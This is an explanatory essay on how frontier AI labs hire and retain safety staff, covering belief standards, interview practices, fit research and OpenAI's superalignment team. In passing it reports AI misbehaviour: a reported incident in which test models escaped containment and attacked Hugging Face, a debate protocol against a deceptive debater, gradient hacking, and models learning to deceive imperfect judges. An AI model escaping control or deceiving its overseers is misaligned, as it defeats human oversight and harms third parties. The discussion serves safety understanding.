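# Belief, hiring and retention on AI company safety teams

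## What safety teams do and what they can ask of a recruit

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each employ safety teams, whose main job is to study or reduce severe harm from the company's own AI systems. Unlike most engineering teams, they have to decide whether a recruit must believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, or whether it is enough to understand why other people believe it, or to be very good at the technical work. The answer depends partly on what the team does and partly on what the employer means by "believe".

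### The kinds of safety team

Alignment researchers try to make AI models act as their developers intend, including models whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. At DeepMind, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team does this work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work.) The team's methods include debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer so that a weaker judge can pick out the truth. A dishonest debater can cheat by breaking an easy problem into many hard pieces and hiding the flaw in one of them. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a fix. The opponent assigns a probability to each piece, and the dishonest debater must then say which probability is wrong, but its own obfuscation prevents it from doing so. Other alignment work is closer to engineering, such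 as building monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Anthropic also has an Interpretability team, which studies how language models work internally.

A different group tests for dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do if it, or someone using it, tried to cause harm. Anthropic says its Frontier Red Team covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. OpenAI gave the job to a Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes the company as saying it now has separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom report to the head of safety.

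Safeguards staff try to stop customers from misusing a model already on sale. They build classifiers that block requests for help with weapons, then attack those classifiers to find weaknesses. Software can now do much of the attacking. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap reports that an automated system matched or beat the best human attack on the company's biological weapons classifiers in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for outside bounty hunters.

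Governance staff write the rules that tie this work to company decisions. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, sets out which security and deployment measures the company expects at each level of dangerous capability. Governance work can also address policy outside the company. Anthropic plans to publish by January 2027 either a proposal on how governments might limit the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one.

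These jobs overlap. Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team develops monitoring for both misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model. Shah and Farquhar say that frontier safety work, which their team once did mostly on its own, now involves a huge number of teams across Google.

That makes headcounts hard to interpret, and recent ones from the companies are hard to find. Shah and Farquhar give none. DeepMind's team last gave a range in August 2024, of 30 to 50 people depending on where one drew the boundary, after growing 39% in 2023 and 37% in the first part of 2024. Anthropic named ten members of its Safeguards Research Team in 2025, but that is one team among several. The only estimate for the industry is an outsider's. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's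 rounding error*, a summary of that column, puts the number at about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Some 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

These numbers come from a columnist and aren't based on an agreed definition of safety work. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, counted only about 30 people working on AGI safety there before a run of departures in 2024. Growth may explain some of the gap between 30 and 200, but a good part of it probably comes from counting different jobs.

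### The catastrophic risk argument

The catastrophic risk argument is that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower very large numbers of people, possibly everyone. One premise is that AI is advancing quickly. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers, including those who build AI. Another premise is that developers don't write the behaviour of such systems by hand. They "grow them more than we build them", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Developers therefore cannot be sure beforehand what a model will do, and training might produce a system with goals they never intended. Such a system would have reason to resist correction and gather resources,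 since both help with almost any goal. If it were more capable than the people trying to stop it, they might fail. A person could also cause a catastrophe by using a capable model to make a biological weapon, for example, even if the model had no unintended goals.

The main reason for doubt is that this is a chain of forecasts about systems nobody has yet built. Goldman reported that in 2024 the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the threat overhyped and thought AGI was still decades away. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes the complaint more rudely by imagining a drone safety programme that neglects experienced aviation engineers and pays enthusiasts to worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones. Greenwood adds that the enthusiasts all believe in the dogs already. If a team hires only people who accept the risk, their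 agreement is no evidence that the risk is real.

Newton (2026) concedes in *The AI safety vibe shift* that companies warning about their own products can reasonably be accused of marketing, or of trying to shape regulation to suit themselves.

The doubt about timing looks weaker now. In July 2026, as Constantin recounts, models that OpenAI was testing escaped the closed system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so escape from a developer's control is no longer purely hypothetical. A break-in at one company is still far less severe than the death or subjugation of most of humanity, and informed people continue to disagree about how likely AI is to progress from one to the other.

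### What "belief" can mean

An employer who wants recruits to "believe in the risk" may have any of four things in mind.

A safety team might ask a recruit for a probability of catastrophe, but the number is hard to interpret unless the question specifies an outcome, a date and a class of systems. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its models at the time posed a very low but not negligible risk of catastrophic sabotage. A candidate who answers "very low" in an interview might be agreeing with that judgment, or might be talking about future models and disagreeing with the company.

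A person's risk belief combines the probability they assign to harm from AI with their view of when powerful AI will arrive. On timing, Amodei said in early 2025 that he was perhaps 70 or 80 percent confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would arrive within about two to four years. This is a forecast of capability only, and someone could share it while expecting everything to go well.

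Many people think the danger is real but aren't motivated to spend their careers working on it. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September 2026 poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Most Americans would therefore meet a standard that required only belief in a moderate risk, but very few of them are applying to alignment teams.

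The last is support for the company's strategy, which for a frontier lab means building the technology while trying to make it safe. Some of the people most worried about AI reject this strategy. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risk, signed a statement accusing Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first (press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a wider and acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. A company's strategy can also change. In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both called for AI development to slow down (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026), so a recruit who backed a company's plan in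 spring might have been backing a different one by autumn.

Employers tend to group several of these under the name "mission alignment", meaning commitment to the stated purpose of the team or company. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) describes a version for DeepMind's team that combines a view of timing, a view of the risk and a sense of responsibility, but allows disagreement about the best plan.

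Understanding, the ability to state the risk argument accurately and reason with it, is separate from all four. Someone can understand the argument well and think it fails at the third step, or accept its conclusion on a friend's authority without being able to name the steps. Technical skill, the ability to build the monitor or run the experiment, is separate from all of these.

### Two candidates

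Suppose two people apply for the same job. Both are invented.

| | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe this century | 1% | 50% |
| Arrival of powerful AI | Within three years | In about twenty years |
| Motivation | Wants to make this her career | Wants an interesting job for a while |
| Company's strategy | Supports it | Thinks the company should stop training new models |
| Understanding | Can set out the argument and name the step she doubts | Knows the conclusion, cannot say why a model would resist correction |
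| Technical skill | Builds monitors that work | Needs help with routine experiments |

A recruiter who sorts by the first row would hire Owen, which seems a strange choice on every other row. The rows are also independent. A different Owen, still at 50% and still the weaker engineer, could know the argument thoroughly and work at it with a dedication Ruth lacks.

Even at 1%, Ruth has good reason to care about the work. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of it means 80 million expected deaths, which is more than enough to justify a career. Owen's figure gives four billion. Their estimates differ fifty-fold, but the team faces the same danger whichever of them it hires. If Ruth's monitors catch twice as many sabotage attempts as Owen's would, they do so whatever she thinks the odds are.

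A recruit's opinion about risk matters only through its effect on her work. Some safety work has a clear measure of success. A classifier either blocks an attack or lets it through, so a sceptic can improve it as well as anyone. The case for asking about belief is stronger when the work has no such check. Farquhar and Shah say that conceptual arguments about future capabilities and risks drive much of their team's research, because they expect a lot of work on current systems not to carry over to the systems that pose significant risks. Someone doing that research has to choose problems with little feedback and decide how long to keep looking for failures after the tests have passed. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may stop sooner, and may be less willing to delay a product launch over an ambiguous result. Whether people at 1% actually behave this way is an empirical question that a percentage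 given in an interview doesn't settle. For this kind of research, understanding the arguments seems harder to do without than believing them, since a person who can't follow them has little basis for choosing problems.

### The first teams

The early safety teams hardly needed to ask about belief, because few people without it would have applied. DeepMind's founders were interested in AGI safety when they started the company in 2010, at a time when being publicly associated with the subject did not help a researcher's career. The company has had a team working on AGI safety since 2016. Goldman reports that OpenAI has employed AGI safety researchers since its founding. Its best-known safety group, the superalignment team, was formed later and lasted until May 2024.

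Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and rose to vice president of research. He left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which began work in 2021.

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave the fullest account of why he and his future cofounders left OpenAI. They had noticed that models kept improving with more computing power and data, and they forecast that the trend would continue to enormous scale. He said OpenAI's leaders generally agreed. The group also concluded that such an important technology had to be built with great care, but they "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". Fortune describes the concern as too much emphasis on commercial products over safety. The Decoder reports that Amodei told another interviewer he left because he had lost trust in the leadership's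 sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. In a June 2026 interview quoted by Business Today (2026), he asked why one would argue with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

All of this comes from Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main competitor and has good reason to remember the split as one of principle. A timeline in The Decoder includes less flattering details: early differences with OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman, a dispute in 2018 and 2019 over who controlled the language model projects, and Amodei's repeated sense that others were sidelining him. Both versions can be true, and the public accounts don't show how much each motive mattered.

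Even by Amodei's own account, the two sides agreed about how powerful AI would become but disagreed about how to act on that forecast and whom to trust. If an interviewer at OpenAI in 2019 had asked candidates only whether they expected scaling to work, people on both sides would have passed.

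## Choosing and testing a hiring standard

An employer that wants more than technical skill has to state what else it requires, then judge within a few hours whether an applicant it doesn't know meets that requirement. DeepMind published its wording for safety researchers in 2022, 2025 and 2026, and increasingly asked about belief over that time. OpenAI and Anthropic vary their wording by team.

### DeepMind's criteria in 2022, 2025 and 2026

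In May 2022 DeepMind was recruiting for two groups, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, which later grew into the present AGI Safety and Alignment Team. Applicants had to explain why they wanted to join. Rohin Shah, who now leads the team, told a candidate that without an explicit question, people often sent no cover letter, or one that didn't say why they wanted to join. He then couldn't tell whether they were uninterested in alignment or just hadn't explained their interest. The team had a lot of applications, so it had to filter out uninterested applicants before the interviews.

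Interest is a weak requirement, because someone can find alignment fascinating and still think catastrophe very unlikely. Scalable Alignment also welcomed people who cared about other harms from language models, provided they were excited about removing those harms even where humans would struggle to notice them. The Alignment group came closer to requiring belief. Its members described their common ground as reducing existential risk (human extinction or something comparably permanent). Anyone who wanted to start a project had to convince a manager that it would reduce that risk about as well as the alternatives.

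By 2025 Google DeepMind was telling applicants that they often overestimated the team's requirements. They didn't need to have read hundreds of papers or have their own plan for solving alignment. The team would look for "understanding of the basic motivation for AI alignment" and an ability to reason about systems that nobody had built yet. Shah's sample question was whether an AI assistant would "gradient hack" if it learned about its own training. Gradient hacking is when a model deliberately behaves in ways that steer its training, for example to protect a goal that the training would otherwise remove. The question is too vague to have a correct answer, and candidates could ask what the term meant. The interviewers wanted to see how they thought about a confusing problem.

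In July 2026 Google DeepMind put "mission alignment" at the top of its list. It wrote that people on the team are "bought into" the idea that AGI might come soon and that it creates "potentially existential risks for humanity". The team said it gets a lot done because its members agree on the mission, even though they disagree about the plan.

The stated requirement changed from interest to understanding, and then to acceptance. Ruth, the invented engineer who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1%, would have easily met the 2025 criterion. In 2026, her chances would depend on how much weight an interviewer gave the word "potentially".

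None of this proves that DeepMind hired different people. The 2025 wording set a minimum and was meant to encourage applicants who underrated themselves, while the 2026 wording described the people already on the team. Both could be true of the same staff. Concern about existential risk was also plain in 2022. DeepMind did not say in any of the three posts how many people it turned down, or why.

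The 2026 wording may have had more effect on who applied. DeepMind openly tried to attract people who liked its approach, which favours producing evidence over advocacy and future systems over present ones. A sceptic who reads that everyone on the team is "bought into" existential risk may not apply, and the team would not know that the wording had put them off.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

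OpenAI's job advertisements set different standards even within its Safety Systems division. For *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, OpenAI wants strong engineers and researchers who are motivated by the safety of AI agents. It does not require experience in safety or alignment, and it welcomes people who have only recently realised that the field matters. The ideal candidate for *Researcher, Misalignment Research* already thinks about the problems "night and day", shares the company's mission and has at least four years' experience in safety research or a related field. The Preparedness team's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* falls somewhere in between, calling for enthusiasm about long-term AI safety and deep thought about technical paths to safe AGI. For a job in alignment oversight, OpenAI puts hands-on experience with large models first.

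These differences make some sense given the work. The agent safety researchers study real incidents and can measure whether a fix reduces them. The misalignment researchers try to identify risks "far in advance of when they can pose harm", so they may not know for a long time whether they have picked the right ones. Conviction is more useful in the misalignment job, although it pays less, at $295,000 to $445,000 a year compared with $380,000 to $500,000 for the agent safety job.

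All of these criteria appear under the heading "You might thrive in this role if you", which gives recruiters a lot of discretion. An applicant who thinks about misalignment only at work could presumably still get an interview.

Anthropic's wording for alignment researchers is milder. Its advertisement for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is for work on risks from powerful future systems, the kind of research for which a belief standard has most appeal. But the company asks for significant engineering experience, some experience of empirical AI research and "some familiarity" with technical safety research. The last of its six criteria is "Care about the impacts of AI", which almost anyone could claim to meet. An earlier version had the same six criteria and a salary of $315,000 to $340,000, which Anthropic later raised to $350,000 to $500,000.

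Anthropic asks for more from its fellows, who spend four months on a safety project with a mentor from the company. It wants them to be motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and it puts this first.

The mild wording of the alignment advertisement is also a little misleading, because Anthropic has a standard for the whole company. Anthropic tells applicants on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that the mission is "the final arbiter in our decisions". Every candidate who gets far enough also has an interview about their commitment to it.

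### The case for each standard

A belief standard is easiest to defend when researchers choose their own problems. In 2025 most members of DeepMind's team could work on what they liked if they found collaborators and convinced Shah that the project had a plausible route to reducing harm. Someone who thought the danger was imaginary would have to rely on other people's judgment of what mattered when arguing for a project. They might argue well, but they would probably be slower to notice when a successful project was no longer relevant.

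How much a recruit's beliefs matter depends on who sets the team's priorities. Shah guessed, with what he called a "completely made up number", that his views drove roughly half of the team's priorities. Staff working on DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had less freedom and more assigned tasks. A recruit to a team like that can rely to some extent on the leader's convictions, but the leader has no one else's to fall back on, so the case for asking about belief is stronger when hiring the head of a team than when hiring its tenth engineer.

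DeepMind also argues that a shared mission makes its team better at coordinating. The claim is plausible, but it comes from a recruitment post, where an employer has reason to describe its team favorably. More usefully, DeepMind admits in the same post that the team's focus on future systems has probably made it late to some valuable work on present ones. People who share a strong view of where the danger lies can overlook the same things, which is a problem for managing the team as well as for hiring.

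A company that requires candidates to understand the catastrophic risk argument, rather than believe its conclusion, can hire people who doubt it. It can also test candidates properly, by asking them to set out the argument, pick its weakest step and say what evidence would strengthen or break it. Ruth could do this. Owen, her invented rival, would soon struggle, because he believes the conclusion at 50% but can't explain why a model would resist correction. A candidate can memorise the conclusion in a minute, but faking the reasoning would take so much study that they would more or less acquire the skill.

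This standard has weaknesses too. An interviewer who is sure of the risk may mark down a sceptic's reasoning because of its conclusion, which turns the standard into a test of belief. Understanding the argument also doesn't give someone a motive to reduce the risk, so a person who analyses it well can still spend three years on whichever part they most enjoy.

The third option is to hire for skill alone. This gives the largest pool of candidates, and Shah's account of his team's needs makes it more attractive than it was a few years ago. DeepMind has to produce a single version of its Gemini model that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it handles. A change made for safety can unexpectedly hurt performance on several of the others. According to the summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with him, Shah thinks the team's bottleneck has moved from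 ideas to implementation. He told Wiblin that the team increasingly needs people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", and that this means more software engineering relative to machine learning research. OpenAI's superalignment team had also set out to recruit machine learning experts, though for research.

Work of this kind has a clear measure of success, so an engineer's views on extinction hardly matter. Many engineers insist on testing products that pose no risk of extinction, and patience and professional pride may be enough to make an engineer refuse when a product manager asks her to ship a safety filter she hasn't finished testing.

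There is also precedent for hiring from a large pool. Anthropic says that about half of its technical staff had no previous machine learning experience. A company that can teach machine learning to a good physicist can presumably teach her the catastrophic risk argument as well, which takes much less time, but teaching her to care about it is harder. If a company has to choose what to screen for before hiring, this is a reason to assess motivation and give less weight to prior knowledge.

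### Rohin Shah's doubts about catastrophe

Shah shows that a person can commit a career to this work without holding the strongest version of the belief. He has worked on AI safety since 2017. In December 2025 he recorded the interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and stressed that he was speaking for himself, not Google. He said he knew of no compelling argument that AI systems will turn catastrophically against human interests by default. Wiblin describes this as a minority position and writes that most people working on AI safety think AI will probably end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless developers make a massive effort.

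Shah disagrees with one step in the argument. If developers reward a model for work that looks good to imperfect judges, he thinks the model could quite easily learn to deceive them, and that this may even be likely. But it would have learned to deceive on tasks that last a week, or a month at most, so he argues that the natural prediction is a model that cheats to get a high score by the end of the task. To want to take over the world, it would need much longer-term ambitions. Shah knows of no argument that rules out deception spreading from short tasks to long ones. He therefore calls catastrophe plausible but declines to call it the default.

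He also expects many of the problems to appear early, in systems too weak to take over, so researchers can work on them then. He takes little comfort from the good behaviour of existing models, because the arguments that first worried him were about systems whose reasoning people can't follow, and in late 2025 he didn't think such systems existed yet.

Parts of this are open to challenge, since a model that pursues only a short-term goal, such as a high score, can still do a lot of damage. Shah also gave the interview seven months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, so his views may have changed since. For a recruiter, though, his practical conclusion matters more than the probability. He thinks the arguments for catastrophe are good enough "to justify a significant amount of effort into averting it", and he has made that effort for most of a decade.

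Shah also co-wrote the July 2026 hiring post. Being "bought into" potentially existential risk most naturally means finding catastrophe plausible enough to be worth working on. It can't mean expecting catastrophe, because Shah doesn't expect it and the standard would exclude him from his own team. Requiring plausibility is much easier to defend than requiring a high probability, and Ruth could meet that standard with an estimate of 1%.

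Shah's career alone doesn't show how doubters behave in general. He was worried before he was senior, and "plausible" may mean quite a high probability. But his example rules out the simplest version of the belief standard, in which a higher estimate of doom makes someone a better safety researcher.

### How the companies test for commitment

DeepMind starts by encouraging applicants to send a note with one paragraph on why they would be good at the job and another on why they want it, both in blunt language. The team warns that a real person will read the note and is "made sad by jargon and empty phrases". Recruiters then review the notes alongside the CVs. They find it hard to judge mission alignment from a CV, so the note is especially important for people whose past jobs had nothing to do with extreme risks from AI.

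The remaining candidates take a short screening interview. It has no stock coding puzzles, and the team designed it so that long practice wouldn't help much. A fairly small number go on to about four longer interviews, and a very small number reach a last round that matches them with a team. The process usually takes at least a couple of months. DeepMind allows candidates to use coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) in all its engineering interviews, and it expects most people who refuse to use them to fail.

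Anthropic forbids AI tools in live interviews unless it has told candidates otherwise. Candidates go through up to five rounds of interviews and tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. One of these is a culture interview about their values, worldview and ethical dilemmas.

Axios' *Scoop* has the best account of that interview. Every candidate is interviewed by an employee whom colleagues have nominated for the task. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the share price went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said the questions vary because Anthropic suggests them to interviewers but doesn't fully script them. Candidates also have to describe a moral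 quandary they have faced and how they dealt with it.

Accounts differ on when Anthropic began asking the share price question. Two former employees told Axios that it didn't use to be part of the process. Posts on Blind, a website where employees discuss their companies anonymously, suggest that candidates were getting it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that the company has had a culture interview "since day one". The most likely explanation seems to be that Anthropic always had the interview and added the question later. It would make sense to add a question about worthless shares once the shares had become very valuable, and Dario Amodei has reportedly wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

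The question asks whether a candidate would put safety ahead of her own money and whether she would support the company in doing so, not how likely she thinks catastrophe is. Owen, who thinks Anthropic and its competitors should stop training new models anyway, could enthusiastically say yes. The question is also a hypothetical one about shares the candidate doesn't own yet, so she gives up nothing by saying yes.

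Answering honestly may hurt a candidate's chances. One writer on Blind reported telling an interviewer that they would not be happy if the company's stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". This is a single anonymous account, and the interviewer may have disliked something else. But almost nobody would be happy to lose a fortune, and if interviewers reward candidates who say they would be, they select for willingness to make that claim. A better follow-up would be to ask about something the candidate has already given up.

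### What coaching does to the test

Some candidates now pay for private coaching before Anthropic's interviews, and a Bloomberg television report put average spending at $4,600. Coaches advise on likely questions, and some run mock interviews. The coaching covers technical rounds as well as the culture interview, so only part of the money goes on learning to discuss one's values. Aline Lerner, whose company Interviewing.io sells such coaching, pointed out that a few thousand dollars is a sensible investment if it adds $200,000 to a salary.

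Coaching is a bigger problem for a test of belief than for a test of skill. Someone coached in programming becomes a better programmer, but a candidate may learn to talk about the mission without any change in her motives.

Suppose 100 people apply and 30 of them hold the belief that the company wants. If 80% of the believers and 30% of the others pass the interview, that is 24 believers and 21 others. Believers then make up 53% of the 45 people who pass, up from 30% of the applicants. But nearly half of those who pass still don't hold the belief, and six people who do hold it are rejected.

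Now suppose coaching doubles the pass rate of the others to 60%. The same 24 believers pass, along with 42 others, so the believers' share falls to 36%. After 100 in-depth conversations about values, the company has a group only slightly more committed than one chosen at random. Coaching might also help sincere people who express themselves badly, but even if it raised the believers' pass rate to 95%, their share would rise only to about 40%.

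The result depends mostly on how many non-believers pass, because there are more of them. For believers to make up 90% of those who pass, an interview that passes 80% of believers could let through only two or three of the 70 non-believers. That would be hard to achieve in an hour's conversation with someone who badly wants the job and knows what the company hopes to hear.

Coaching should help less with DeepMind's gradient hacking question. A coach can explain the term in advance, but the interviewer can change the scenario to see whether the candidate can still reason about it.

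### What research on fit can tell a safety team

Psychologists have for decades studied person-organisation fit, a concept close to mission alignment. It means the compatibility between a person and an employer, and is often measured by how similar their values are. Amy Kristof-Brown and colleagues pooled the results of many earlier studies in 2005, and Arthur, Bell and colleagues did the same in *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (2006). Both reviews report correlations corrected for measurement error, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

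| Review | Fit and job performance | Fit and turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Kristof-Brown and colleagues | .07 (22 results, 5,827 people) | −.14 (10 results, 2,157 people) |
| Arthur and colleagues | .15 (36 results, 5,377 people) | .24 (8 results, 2,476 people) |

The minus sign means that people who fitted better were less likely to leave. Arthur and colleagues report how well fit predicts turnover as a positive number, so only the sizes are comparable.

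The correlations between fit and both performance and leaving are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that it accounts for, so fit accounts for between about 0.5% and 2% of differences in performance, and between 2% and 6% of differences in who leaves. The correlations also vary a lot between workplaces. For performance, Kristof-Brown and colleagues give a range of −.14 to .27 for the middle 80% of settings, so in some organisations people who fit better may do slightly worse. Arthur and colleagues likewise could not rule out a correlation of zero for either outcome.

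Fit predicts how people feel much better than what they do. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found that it had a correlation of .44 with job satisfaction and −.35 with the intention to quit, but −.14 with actually quitting. A safety team that hires for mission alignment can expect happier staff, but it has less reason to expect better research or long careers.

Another of their results bears directly on culture interviews. People's judgements of how well a candidate fitted the organisation correlated .50 with whether the candidate got an offer. When researchers instead measured the candidate and the organisation separately and compared them, the correlation was .03. Each correlation comes from only a handful of studies, but they suggest that the feeling of a good fit influences hiring a great deal. That feeling may have little to do with any similarity that researchers can measure, and may just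 reflect that the conversation went well.

The same problem affects the more encouraging findings. Fit had a correlation of .27 with helpful behaviour beyond a person's formal duties, which a safety team would value. In the three studies where different people rated the employee, the organisation and the behaviour, the correlation was only .06. Much of the apparent benefit may come from one person giving favourable answers to several questions.

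Arthur and colleagues conclude that employers should be wary of using fit to choose staff. They argue that a company that rejects people for poor fit is using a test, and should have to show that the test predicts something relevant to the job. US federal guidelines accept performance and length of service as such outcomes, but don't list job satisfaction. *Job-Fit Measures*, from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), also describes research on using fit to screen people out as still "in its infancy". Employers more often use fit measures early in hiring, so that applicants who wouldn't like the job can find that out for themselves. DeepMind's frank description of its approach can serve the same purpose without interviewers having to judge applicants' sincerity.

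It is unclear how far these findings apply to safety teams. Both reviews are older than every frontier lab, and none of the studies behind them measured beliefs about risk. The studies covered ordinary jobs, in which supervisors could usually tell whether the work was good. The best argument for a belief standard concerns research whose quality nobody can judge for years, so a performance rating might miss the benefit that belief is supposed to bring. The research therefore can't show that belief is useless in such a job. But it does undermine the assumption that people who share an employer's mission automatically do better work, so a company that wants to reject candidates for not sharing its mission would need to show that this affects their work.

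The research on interviews transfers more easily, because it is about method. Sackett and colleagues (2022) re-examined how well different hiring tests predict performance. Employers only see how the people they hire perform, so researchers adjust for the candidates who weren't hired, and Sackett's group argued that many earlier adjustments had been too large. The State of AI reports that, after correction, structured interviews were the best single predictor, ahead of cognitive ability tests. Work samples, in which a candidate does part of the job, ranked lower than in older studies but still predicted performance fairly well.

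A structured interview puts the same questions to everyone in the same order and scores the answers on a fixed scale, preferably with more than one scorer. The State of AI attributes nearly all of its advantage to this standardisation. In older estimates, structured interviews correlated .51 with performance and unstructured ones .38. Anthropic's culture interview seems to lose some of that advantage, because it uses suggested questions and candidates remember different versions of them. The company may think that a more natural conversation is harder to rehearse for. It could keep some of the benefits of both approaches by varying the scenario while scoring every answer against the same written criteria, such as whether the candidate recognised a real downside and whether the example from her own life involved one.

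### What a belief requirement costs in skill

Even a perfect test of belief would tend to lower the skill of the best available candidate, because it shrinks the pool. Suppose again that 30 of 100 applicants are believers, and suppose that skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and is unrelated to belief. A standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average, and about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of it. On average, the best of the 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in skill, and the best of the 30 about 2.0. By insisting on belief, the company gives up about half a standard deviation of skill.

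The loss from hiring only believers grows if the company needs more people. The ten best of 100 candidates average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the ten best of the 30 believers average about 1.1, because the company has to take a third of the believers instead of the top few.

These figures assume that the company can see skill perfectly, which it can't. Suppose its technical tests have a correlation of .5 with later performance, close to the old estimate for structured interviews. Only half of an applicant's advantage on the tests would then carry over to performance, so the loss for a single hire would fall from about 0.46 standard deviations to 0.23. Now suppose that belief has a correlation of .15 with performance, the figure Arthur and colleagues found for fit in general. If 30 of every 100 applicants are believers, the average believer would perform about 0.23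 standard deviations better than the average applicant, which almost exactly offsets the loss. With Kristof-Brown and colleagues' figure of .07, the gain is only about 0.11, and the company would do better to ignore belief.

This arithmetic is too rough to run a safety team on, because its numbers come from other kinds of work. People who have thought hard about AI risk may also be more skilled at safety research than the average applicant, in which case the requirement would sacrifice less skill. But the arithmetic does give an idea of how much belief has to improve someone's work for a requirement to be worthwhile. If belief matters no more to a job than fit does in an ordinary office, a strict requirement roughly breaks even at best, and only with a perfect test. Once coached candidates start passing, the company is still choosing from a smaller pool but hires fewer believers. In a job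 where belief determines whether someone picks the right problem, the gain could be several times larger and the requirement well worth having.

A company can avoid most of this downside by counting commitment in a candidate's favour without requiring it. Ruth could then make up for a lukewarm answer with an excellent monitor. Understanding makes more sense as a firm requirement, at least for research jobs. For implementation jobs, a work sample and some evidence of care would probably be enough.

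A long test may be the most informative. Over the four months of Anthropic's fellowship, mentors can watch how a person chooses what to do next and how she reacts when an experiment fails. More than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers, and over 40% received a full-time offer. Fellows also make a modest financial sacrifice. The fellowship pays $3,850 a week in the United States, or about $200,000 a year, while the salary for the alignment job starts at $350,000. Someone who only wants the money could still accept four months of lower pay for a good chance at the larger salary, but she would have to do safety research during that time.

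## OpenAI's superalignment team and the teams dissolved after it

OpenAI's superalignment team had a sensible hiring standard, a famous leader and a public promise of resources, but it lasted just over ten months. It is the best-documented case of a frontier lab founding a team to prevent catastrophe and then closing it. Much of the documentation comes from anonymous sources, so some parts of the story are better supported than others.

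### The July 2023 announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. It also admitted that the company had no way to control such a system. Developers at the time relied heavily on people's ratings of a model's answers, and people can't usefully rate work they don't understand.

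OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, by mid-2027. It planned for a few dozen researchers to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, run it on a vast number of chips, and have it work out how to align more capable systems. To trust the system, they would need training methods in which AI models help people judge difficult work, as well as automatic searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. As a final check, the researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their tests caught them.

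Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had been head of alignment since 2021. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the four years. Compute means computing power, which in practice is access to expensive chips called GPUs. The company described the team as its main research bet on the problem, but expected many other teams to contribute.

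Leike gave a rough timetable in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview from the same month. He said the team should have a good idea of which techniques would work within two years, and the automated researcher should be mostly finished within three. If the team missed its goal, he said, it would have to tell the public. OpenAI closed the team before the two years were up.

### Whom the team wanted

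Most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined the superalignment team, according to a tweet by Leike quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). Some members of the old team had aligned the models OpenAI was selling, while others had studied problems that no existing model had yet. By mid-2023, work on current models had spread across the company, and Leike told AXRP that it probably involved more than a hundred people. The superalignment team, which had about 20 members, continued the work on future problems. Leike expected it to have perhaps 30 members by the end of the year and no more than 100 before the four years were up.

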